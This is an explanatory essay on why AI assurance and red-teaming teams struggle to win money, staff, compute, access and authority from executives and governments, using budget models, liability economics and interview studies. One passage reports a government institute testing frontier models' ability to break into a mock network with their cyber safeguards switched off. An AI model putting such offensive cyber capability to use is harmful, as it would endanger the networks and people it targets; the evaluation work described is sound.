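# Why AI safety and assurance teams struggle to win resources from executives and governments

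## What assurance teams need and who decides whether they get it

The UK government defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) includes several rather different activities under this definition. Auditors examine a system or the policies around it. Impact assessors estimate before launch how a system will affect people. Red teams attack a system to see what harmful output they can provoke. The people who do this work, here called assurance teams, sit inside the companies that build or use AI, at outside firms, and in government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

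Almost no assurance team sets its own budget. Executives and the board set it in a company, and ministers, finance ministries and legislatures set it in government. They weigh a request for testing against everything else they could spend the money on, and they usually know much less about AI than the person asking.

### A lending model and a cyber range

Before a bank relies on a statistical model it has built to predict which loan applicants will repay, its in-house validators check the model's design and assumptions and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did. They keep monitoring the model after launch, because one that fitted last year's borrowers may not fit next year's. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these steps for bank models in general. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because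 the regulators considered them too new. For an ordinary lending model, though, this work is routine, and validators can use established methods for most of the work of judging whether the model is fit for its intended use.

Another job for assurance teams is testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) for cyber-attack skills. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how well models could break into a cyber range, a mock computer network. Its researchers gave this range stronger defences than an earlier one and did not deliberately leave a way in. They switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Testers can run this kind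 of test before a model is released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-release testing by the UK and US bodies found safety problems, which the developers fixed before launch.

The institute's researchers had to build harder test ranges after another model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the older one in April 2026. Designing new tests is part of safety research, which studies how to make AI systems behave safely. Roughly, safety researchers produce methods, including tests, and assurance teams apply them to a particular system and report to a decision-maker. At the frontier, the same people often do both. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes assurance for large language models as still in its "infancy" (*Mind the Gap*).

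A bank can estimate the cost of validating a lending model because it has validated others. An assurance team that wants money to invent a test cannot promise that the test will work, so its budget request looks much more like a research grant application than a compliance cost.

### Four resources

Assurance teams need money, staff and compute (the processing capacity used to train, run and test AI models). They also need access to examine the system and related records, and the authority to make people act on what they find.

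Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept a list close to this one. The code is voluntary; the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), presents it as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. In the text that the online collection *AI Act Documents* carries, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of people, money, information and compute to those responsible for serious risks. An appendix goes into what a testing team should get:

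- access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards
- earlier test results and other technical information
- enough compute for long runs and repeats
- engineers to fix the bugs that make a model look weaker than it is
- time, with 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most tests

Whoever controls the release date decides how much time an assurance team gets, so time depends on authority. The code's list of resources does not otherwise include authority. The Federal Reserve includes it explicitly, saying that people who challenge a bank's model need expertise, independence and the "organizational standing and influence" to get the model changed.

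A team can have any one of these and lack another. For example, it may have money but struggle to hire because the right people are scarce. Assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to find employees with the full mix of skills, which probably includes machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, according to the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) records similar complaints, with respondents naming shortages of workers, of data and compute, and of funding as separate barriers. Anthropic told the agency at the time that red-teaming talent sat inside private AI labs, which is a problem for a government that has the budget to hire but still has vacancies.

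A shortage of compute can lead assurance teams to underestimate a model, because with more attempts and longer runs it may succeed at an attack it would otherwise have failed. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers risk making this mistake when they rely on low-budget tests, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded test can also weaken the case for a larger budget by making the model look safer than it is.

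An assurance team can have the other three and still lack access. The UK government found that firms under examination may withhold information because they want to protect trade secrets, put commercial delivery first, or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some also fear disclosing too much, since nobody has settled what an assurance team needs to see.

A team with people, machines and full access may still have no power over the launch. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams at frontier developers to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Banks have a milder version of this problem. US regulators expect banks to validate a model before first using it, but they accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

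### One request inside a company

Suppose a cyber-testing team at a frontier developer notices that its test runs ended while the model was still making progress. The result probably understates what the model can do. The team wants more compute, two more engineers, and an agreement that the release will wait for a second round of tests.

An assurance team first has to find a problem and report it accurately, and other people can prevent either. A product manager who controls which version of the model the testers get can prevent them from ever seeing the problem. The team's own manager can narrow the test or soften the write-up.

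Next, somebody has to turn "the runs ended too early" into a proposal for a specific number of compute hours, two salaries, and a three-week delay. If nobody on the team can do that, or their manager thinks the request can't succeed, it never reaches an executive who could refuse it, and there may be no record that anyone wanted to ask.

The proposal then needs a sponsor who takes part in the budget round. In the version of the EU code in *AI Act Documents*, the heads of research or product are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages those risks and must not also run research or product. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, and a board committee oversees all of this. The risk executive is the natural sponsor for the testing team but can still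 decline, perhaps because another team's request looks more urgent. In a company without such an executive, the team has to ask the head of research or product, whose launch it proposes to delay.

Once an assurance team's request has a sponsor, it still has to compete with others. Safety research, capability research (work to make models more powerful) and paying customers all draw on the same stock of compute, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats the division among them as a single problem. The head of a rival team can win by showing a larger or quicker return, with no need to argue against safety. A finance chief who ranks bids by return can put the testers last without disputing their finding.

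The chief executive or an executive committee decides what an assurance team gets, and the board can in principle overrule them. The team may well get only part of what it requested, such as the engineers and some of the compute, but no delay.

An assurance team may not receive the resources it has been promised. The managers who schedule work on the company's machines can make the team's tests wait for a training run, and recruiters can leave its two posts unfilled. An allocation can also shrink later. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, so a team that had won a share would have had to keep winning it.

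Public commitments have begun to affect this process. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and leave open what resources the monitoring teams will get. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that the accord behind the pledges sets aside no compute for safety research.

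An outside firm reaches the decision-maker more directly, because the decision-maker is its client. External assurance is done by a body independent of the developer. Groves and colleagues call it second-party when the assurer has a contract with the company it examines and third-party when it has none. A contract brings in fees and usually some access, but it also gives the client a way to punish the assurer for bad news. Respondents told NTIA that auditors could become captive to the companies that hire them, and one, the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought companies might avoid truly rigorous auditors. An assurer without a contract avoids that pressure but has to find its money and access elsewhere.

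### The same request inside a government

Suppose a government testing body finds that its cyber tests are too short. Its request passes through the same stages, but more people can stop it, and the first of them works for the developer, which has the model the testers need. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically share non-public information through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. A developer that offers access only a few days before launch limits how much the testers can find.

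If there is a finding, the body's director turns it into a proposal for the parent department. Finance officials there can leave it out of the department's bid or merge it into a larger budget line, where it is easy to cut. Its sponsor is a minister (in the United States, a cabinet secretary), who may prefer to use their influence on something voters have heard of. The request competes first with the department's other programmes and then, as part of the department's total bid, with hospitals, defence and everything else the state pays for. The finance ministry can remove it at this second stage, before any legislator sees it. The Treasury has this role in the UK, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget has it in the US.

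The legislature makes the formal decision through an appropriation, a legal grant of money to a public body, usually for one year. Committees in the US Congress can cut the sum, attach conditions or add money that nobody in the executive requested. The UK Parliament votes on the government's spending plans but rarely alters them, so the department and the Treasury have usually settled the amount before the vote.

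Even after an appropriation is approved, it can be hard to use. Public pay scales may put off the engineers the money was meant to hire, and security clearance and purchasing rules can use up months of a one-year grant. A larger budget also gives testers no more power to get access from the developer, so they still have to ask for it unless a law compels the developer to cooperate.

### Four explanations for a refusal

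When a request fails somewhere along these routes, people who have studied or lived through the process tend to reach for one of four explanations:

- The payer's incentives are wrong: the decision-maker would bear the cost of assurance while other people would get most of the benefit.
- The team has communicated its findings badly, and the decision-maker would pay if somebody explained what the findings meant for a choice that has to be made.
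- The evidence is too weak to justify the money, so a decision-maker who understands the proposal perfectly well still has good reason to doubt it.
- Political or organisational power lies elsewhere, and the team has persuaded someone who does not control the budget, the release date or the vote.

All four explanations could be true of a single refusal, but they predict different things. If the problem is poor communication, rewriting the same finding should win money. If the problem is incentives, a rewrite will change little until a law, a customer or an insurer makes refusal more expensive. If the team's sponsor lacks the power to decide, the team can persuade the sponsor and still get nothing. If the evidence is weak, the refusal may be correct, which is uncomfortable for assurance teams. This last explanation is plausible, since even the UK government, which wants the assurance industry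 to grow, concedes that the quality of what the industry sells is currently unclear.

These are harder to tell apart than they should be, because most research on companies consists of interviews with practitioners. Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, such as a proposal that a manager quietly dropped. They can also show when people use one word for different things. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that the purpose of assurance is to help establish whether AI systems are trustworthy, but disagreed about what counts as an evaluation. Several with a background in fields such as finance wanted to reserve "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others found the word useful with clients.

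A study of that size cannot show how common a problem is, or whether a new reporting line caused a budget to rise. Its findings are also harder to interpret when the interviewees are the people who asked for resources and not the people who refused them. An assurance lead who reports that the executives did not understand may be right, but the executives may have understood and thought the evidence was weak.

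## Why preventing harm is hard to justify on a budget

A company's incentive to pay for assurance can be weak because successful assurance produces little visible evidence of its value, much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people outside the company, and a competitor that skips the work may release its product first.

Suppose a company sells an AI system that has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident. An incident would cost the company $500 million in repairs, fines and lost customers. The total cost to society, including the company, would be $10 billion. An assurance team proposes a testing programme that would cost $15 million a year and cut the annual chance of an incident to 1%.

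The programme reduces the risk by one percentage point, so the company's expected gain is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year. Because the programme costs $15 million a year, the company would lose $10 million a year on average, and its finance chief refuses to fund it. Society's expected gain is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so a government deciding on everyone's behalf should fund it.

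### A clean record proves little

If the company funds the programme anyway, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, compared with about 82% without the programme. A decade without an incident is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the programme, so a new finance chief who finds $150 million in past spending and no incidents can't tell from that record whether the team was excellent or useless.

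MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?*, written with the consultancy BCG, makes the same point about responsible AI, the name many companies give to their work on fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. It says the best return on this work may be "the sound of silence", meaning that no problems surface. But it also warns that companies that invest very little may see no problems either, because they aren't looking for them.

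A team can partly get round this by counting things that happen more often than disasters, such as dangerous behaviours that it found and engineers fixed before launch. But somebody then has to estimate how many of those behaviours would have caused incidents, and that estimate is usually a guess.

### Harm to outsiders

Economists call harm an external cost when it falls on people other than those who made the decision. In the example, $9.5 billion of the $10 billion is external. Liability law can make the company pay for some of it.

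The company changes its mind when its own loss reaches $1.5 billion, because 1% of that is $15 million. It already stands to lose $500 million, so courts would have to make it pay another $1 billion, or about 10.5% of the harm to others. If the company cares only about its average loss, being certain to pay a tenth of the damage is equivalent to having about a one-in-ten chance of paying for all of it.

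So fairly modest liability is enough to get this programme funded, but not everything society would want. If the company stands to lose $1.5 billion, it will pay at most $15 million a year to remove a percentage point of risk, while the same reduction is worth $100 million to society as a whole.

The effect of liability is also limited, because shareholders in an ordinary company can lose only what they invested. If the whole company in the example is worth $1 billion, its owners can lose at most $1 billion, so the programme is worth at most $10 million to them and they refuse it however strict the law is. They would make the same decision if the harm to society were $100 billion instead of $10 billion. Limited liability therefore weakens the incentive most for the worst disasters. A giant developer reaches the limit only in a very large catastrophe, but a start-up can reach it in a much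 smaller one.

### A rival that ships first

Now suppose that liability has raised the company's own loss to $2 billion. The programme costs $15 million and has an expected benefit of $20 million, so the company should fund it for an expected net gain of $5 million. But the testing delays the launch by a month, and a rival that skips testing would use that month to take $30 million of profit from the company. The rival faces the same costs and benefits when deciding whether to test.

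| | Rival funds testing | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company funds testing** | both gain $5 million | company loses $25 million, rival gains $30 million |
| **Company skips testing** | company gains $30 million, rival loses $25 million | both get nothing |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $25 million better off skipping. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip and end up with nothing when they could have had $5 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term the Stanford economist Charles Jones used for the race between AI labs in an interview with Gilson (2026). He said each lab reasons that slowing down alone would not stop the others, and that it may be safer than they are, so it might as well race.

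Liability alone would offset the $30 million only if the law raised the company's own loss to $4.5 billion, three times the earlier break-even point. A rule requiring both companies to run the programme would work without extra liability, because neither would fall a month behind the other.

Economists have built formal models of such races for at least a decade, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reviews several of them. The models show how competition could lead developers to neglect safety, but they don't measure how much safety work it has stopped. Journalists have reported on the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations they could justify only with steadily better models. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told MIT Sloan Management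 Review that the rush into generative AI had already led technology companies to shrink their safety and security teams. Both accounts fit the theory, though companies also cut teams for other reasons.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

So far the company has been offered one programme at a fixed price, but often it can choose how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, from attack.

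Their model starts with the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. Call the product L. Without extra security, an attempt succeeds with probability v, so the company's expected loss is v × L. If the company spends an amount z on security, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

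The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is its cost.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. Information that nobody can breach stays safe at any level of spending. With no spending, the probability stays at v. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it, but enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the company likes. They also assume the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. It should then keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

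Those assumptions don't yet give a percentage. For that, Gordon and Loeb tried two families of functions, in which α and β describe how well security spending works:

- S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α above 0 and β at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), with α above 0

In both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often much less. When β is 1 in the first family, the best amount is (√(αvL) − 1) / α, which is never more than a quarter of the expected loss. The limit exists because returns diminish. The first dollars remove most of the risk, and beyond some point additional spending costs the company more than it saves.

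The second family also implies that a company may do best to spend nothing on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much for the risk removed. By the same reasoning, testing the most dangerous-looking AI system isn't automatically the best use of a budget.

To apply the model to the invented company, we can use the first family with β set to 1 and α chosen so that spending $15 million halves the chance of an incident. The 2% replaces the combined chance that an attack happens and succeeds.

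| Loss the payer counts | Expected yearly loss | Expected gain from the $15 million programme | 37% ceiling | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (company, at first) | $10 million | $5 million | $3.7 million | nothing |
| $1.5 billion (company, break-even) | $30 million | $15 million | $11.0 million | $6.2 million |
| $4.5 billion (company, facing a rival) | $90 million | $45 million | $33.1 million | $21.7 million |
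| $10 billion (society) | $200 million | $100 million | $73.6 million | $39.8 million |

If the company stands to lose $500 million, its first dollar of testing would save it only 67 cents, so it spends nothing. It starts spending once its own loss exceeds $750 million. Society would want to spend nearly $40 million, considerably more than the team asked for.

In the $1.5 billion row, the ceiling is $11 million, although the programme breaks even at $15 million, because the model allows the company to buy a smaller programme, and a $6.2 million version would be the better deal. In practice there may be no smaller version, since a team can't build 40% of a cyber range and test anything on it. Gordon and Loeb assume that there are no new fixed costs, and they note that such costs would raise the best total spending as a share of expected loss, so a finance chief who cites the 37% figure to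 turn down an all-or-nothing programme is misusing it.

The model has more serious problems when applied to advanced AI. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. A company can estimate the chance of a stolen password from past thefts, but it has no such record for a kind of incident that has never happened. In the example, if the true yearly chance is below 0.3%, even society should refuse the $15 million programme, and if it is above 6%, the company should fund it even without liability. Well-informed people could easily disagree by more than the gap between those figures.

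Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A decision-maker who faces ruin is unlikely to be risk-neutral, and would pay more than the model recommends. Limited liability, which the model doesn't cover, has the opposite effect because it caps the loss that owners count. Even for ordinary losses, the model's ceiling on spending doesn't always hold. Other researchers have since relaxed one of the conditions and found that the best level of spending can reach 100% of the expected loss.

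### Jones on existential risk

A government can count harm to everyone, including the catastrophes that Gordon and Loeb leave out. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income would then be worth spending to make human extinction less likely.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption now and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of some years. Spending more means consuming less today but having a better chance of living through the period. At the best share of income, s, the two balance:

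s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first uses rough, cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V. The product is 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP would be worthwhile.

The full calculation adds diminishing returns and a part of the risk that no spending can remove. Its main inputs are:

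- a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything
- half of that risk removable at most
- half of the removable part gone if society spent a whole year's GDP on it
- $10 million per life, in line with the figures US agencies use for safety rules
- ten years before the risk arrives
- no value placed on future generations

With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces that level to 8.3%, while giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%.

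Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. It was zero in 33% of runs, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. With the main inputs, the best amount falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective.

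In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts the main conclusion but doubts that governments behave this way. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. On a rough estimate, the United States has spent up to $3 billion to halve its asteroid risk, or about $0.75 million per American life. Jones's method would use $7.5 million per life. The comparison shows what governments do, so it doesn't refute an argument about what they should do. The gap may arise because a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else for free, so other countries are tempted to let it pay. That country is in the same position as the company with its external costs.

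Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other doubts in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. Extinction may not be equivalent to the sum of individual deaths, and expert surveys about its probability may suffer from overconfidence and leading questions. Lashkari also asks whether one can separate spending on safety from the speed of AI development, since many safety proposals would slow development.

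A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that charities can save a life in poorer countries for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than Jones's figure. The objection is good for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible anywhere, but weaker for a government that already uses a figure of $10 million per life for road safety and clean air. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophe prevention, without appealing to distant generations.

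The weakest input is probably how much the spending reduces the risk. Experts have at least tried to estimate the risk itself, but Jones had to assume a range for how much of it money can remove. An assurance team that quotes the 8.1% to a finance ministry should expect officials to ask how much risk its own tests remove, and Jones's work provides no basis for an answer.

### Whether voters and boards reward prevention

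Ministers also have to consider whether spending wins votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 across more than 3,000 US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but, on average, didn't respond to money spent on preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage, including more than $7 within a single election cycle, so the delay before benefits arrive can't be the whole explanation. They suggest several others, including that relief is often paid to individuals, while nobody can observe how bad a flood would have been without the preparation. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) reports a similar pattern in France, where voters did not reward incumbents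 for prevention plans that reduced the effect of disasters on public finances.

Voters may not know about spending on prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention, and real ballot measures to fund it passed as often as other measures. Short argues in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more.

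The two findings are compatible. Survey respondents learn about the prevention spending before they give their opinion, while voters usually don't. If this explains the difference, a minister could earn some credit for AI testing by announcing it, but should expect little for the incidents it prevents. Floods are also more familiar than AI disasters, and Chevalier doubts that the public could judge whether spending on AI risk is adequate when the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion.

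The evidence about company boards is much thinner. Repenning and Sterman's (2001) paper on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, takes its title from a complaint that an interviewee in The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* also makes about their own company. *Superstitious Learning* adds that companies reward people who resolve crises over those who prevent them. Similarly, in laboratory experiments on investment decisions, people judged an agent by how a gamble turned out, even when they could see exactly what the agent had decided and knew the rest was luck. None of these sources measures how boards treat AI assurance budgets, but it would be surprising if directors didn't share this bias.

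### When safety work pays for itself

Many advocates of responsible AI argue that it is not purely a cost, because it wins customers' trust, increases sales and prevents expensive failures. In the invented example, the programme would need to bring in another $10 million a year to justify its funding. At a profit margin of 20%, that would take an extra $50 million in annual sales, which a large company might well get from a few cautious customers such as banks or hospitals.

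Preventing routine failures could close it too. Suppose the same tests also catch ordinary faults, which happen 20 times a year and cost the company $1 million each. Halving them saves $10 million a year. Because these faults are much more frequent than the rare incident, the finance chief can check within a year or two whether the testing works.

Evidence that companies get such returns is harder to find. MIT Sloan Management Review states that innovation with AI increases when companies have responsible AI practices in place. But well-run, profitable companies may be better at both. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare sales and failures across product lines at, for example, a company that introduced the same testing in some lines before others. The article's own survey also raises doubts about the business case. Of 1,240 respondents at companies with at least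 $100 million in revenue, fewer than half thought their company was prepared to invest adequately in responsible AI. If the returns were large and easy to see, more companies would presumably be pursuing them. Executives may be overlooking a good investment, in which case better communication would help, or they may have looked and found the returns too small.

If one developer's system causes a disaster, customers may become wary of every developer, including the careful ones, so a careful company can lose some of the trust it spent money to build.

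The business case is strongest for preventing frequent failures that the company pays for and for assurance that customers can see. It is much weaker for tests of rare, catastrophic behaviour, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If a team justifies its whole budget by extra sales, executives may cut those tests first and keep the customer-facing certificate.

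## How requests are decided inside companies that use AI

An executive who accepts the business case for assurance may still not control the money to pay for a particular test. In many companies that money comes from the budget of a product team, whose manager is also responsible for the schedule.

Suppose a retailer's board adopts a set of AI principles, including a promise to test the company's systems for bias, and hires three testers to do the testing. One of the company's product teams is building a tool to sort job applications. The team has a budget, an October launch date, and a target for how much recruiter time the tool should save, and the new principles change none of these. In August the testers find that the training data includes very few older applicants, and they ask for $200,000 and six weeks to collect more. The product manager agrees that bias matters, but the money would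 have to come out of the product budget and the manager's bonus depends on launching in October, so the tool launches on time with the old data.

The board may have been sincere about all of its principles, and the product manager broke no rule.

Organisation theorists call this decoupling. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how a company under outside pressure adopts formal policies that make it look legitimate, while the people who do its main work carry on much as before. They borrow the example of a school principal, who can introduce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

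Decoupling can happen when staff ignore the policy, but also when they follow it. If the retailer tested every tool for bias and then launched them all regardless of the results, its staff would keep the board's promise, but applicants would be no better off. Theorists expect this second kind of decoupling to be more common when results are hard to measure and when outsiders are watching, because ignoring a published policy looks dishonest. Both conditions are common in AI.

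### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In late 2019 many companies had not yet hired a responsible AI team. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI in some form. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their companies mostly acted after bad press or under legal pressure. In several cases management set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. One interviewee said the question "Whose job is this?" came up when people raised a new concern.

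Most of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed a few years later did have, or had recently left, official AI ethics jobs at technology companies. They generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they had no authority to require changes and often no budget of their own for work like relabelling a dataset.

Product launches were the most direct obstacle. Product managers controlled money and time, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, which left little time to change it. One interviewee said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams felt they had to release the product.

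Ethics was also hard to express in the numbers that companies used to judge their staff, such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, and he didn't think he ever saw strong enough evidence. When ethics staff recommended a fairness test, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. The question seems fair, since an engineer without a target can't know when the work is finished.

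Reorganisations also made this work harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Ethics staff who lacked formal authority depended on personal relationships and had to persuade one product team after another to accept their help, so a reorganisation that moved a few sympathetic engineers could undo months of work.

It is hard to know how typical these accounts are. Both groups of researchers found some interviewees through referrals. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or their company's lawyers. The people who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated people may have been unable to talk.

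### What has changed since

Companies have formalised the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe individuals improvising, while the later ones describe specialist jobs, routine fairness testing, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, which partly solves the metrics problem. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

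Budgets have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners still often work within schedules and budgets that product teams or model developers set, and some say this leaves time only for superficial checks. Leaders still push back when the work costs money or would delay a launch. The problem seems to be worse at start-ups than at large companies, because start-ups are busy trying to survive. The review covers reorganisations in less detail, but it reports that design, user research and policy jobs in responsible AI are often insecure.

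The 120 studies do not show that three-quarters of companies behave this way. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with an average of 27 people, and most include Americans. Only three observed people at work (a method called contextual inquiry), and only two ran controlled experiments. Most also concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of the kind they were reviewing. Still, many researchers heard the same complaint over six years, so it probably has some basis.

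The theory predicts all these new jobs and checklists, since a decoupled company adopts formal structures without changing its practices to match. They therefore don't show that decoupling is fading. Deng and colleagues point to American companies that responded to anti-discrimination law by building up human resources procedures. Courts accepted the procedures as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices had not changed.

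To tell whether AI assurance is going the same way, a researcher would need to know how often test results changed or delayed a release. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor could truthfully give that answer after one such recommendation in a career, so the figure doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored.

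### Obstacles a company could remove

If product teams hold the money, a company could in principle give some to its assurance team. In *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) looked at why Swiss organisations find this difficult. They interviewed 11 people between June and September 2024, then held a workshop with 13 participants. They sorted the obstacles into five groups and mapped each group by how much control a company has over it in the short term and how tangible, or easy to observe, it is.

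| Obstacles | What interviewees described | Company's control | Tangibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | no dedicated budget, costs and time underestimated | second highest | highest |
| Structural and procedural | unclear ownership, little support from top management | highest | intermediate |
| Conceptual and technical | vague principles, missing metrics | moderate | second lowest |
| Cultural and behavioural | waiting to see what other companies do | moderate | lowest |
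| Regulatory | uncertainty about which rules will apply | lowest | moderate |

Economic obstacles came up the most, and companies often had no dedicated budget for responsible AI. Yet according to the map, budgets and ownership are what a company can change most easily. If that is right, a missing budget is largely a choice, and executives who blame it on uncertain regulation are giving a rather weak excuse.

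The map also suggests why they might spend the money they do have on the wrong things. Managers prefer tangible problems because they can show they have solved them. A manager can show the board a new testing tool within a quarter, but has nothing to show for an agreement about who may delay a launch until somebody uses it.

This was a small pilot, and the researchers placed the obstacles on the map by interpreting the interviews, without measuring either dimension. Several interviewees worked for consultancies, and one for a company that sells AI compliance, so they may have been more inclined than a product manager to see a missing budget as the main problem.

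*Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025) also puts a company's leadership before its tools. Its 24 factors, drawn from interviews and design sessions with 90 specialists, fall into three groups: organisational foundations, the way teams approach the work, and the practice itself. Senior leaders' decisions shape the foundations, and the other two groups depend on those foundations, so even excellent testing tools are likely to achieve little in a company whose leaders are indifferent. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier version of the model, which they developed at Microsoft, in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*.

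That fits the retailer, whose testers did find the problem. But the 90 specialists were describing what they believed was good practice. Nobody has yet used the model to check whether companies that strengthen the foundations then give their teams more money or release safer systems.

### What executives report

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, asked senior executives instead of practitioners. They surveyed 1,000 companies in February and March 2024, and respondents could report more than one arrangement:

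- 51.8% had a responsible AI team drawn from several disciplines
- 45.5% had an AI ethics board or an equivalent
- 45.5% left some or all of the responsibility to business units
- 25.2% had a top executive in a dedicated responsible AI role

These figures probably make companies in general look better than they are. The survey covered only companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, and concentrated on those that had identified specific AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so companies that had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be included. Executives were also describing their own companies. Vorvoreanu and colleagues recommend asking both leaders and team members, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of trouble, but only leaders answered this survey.

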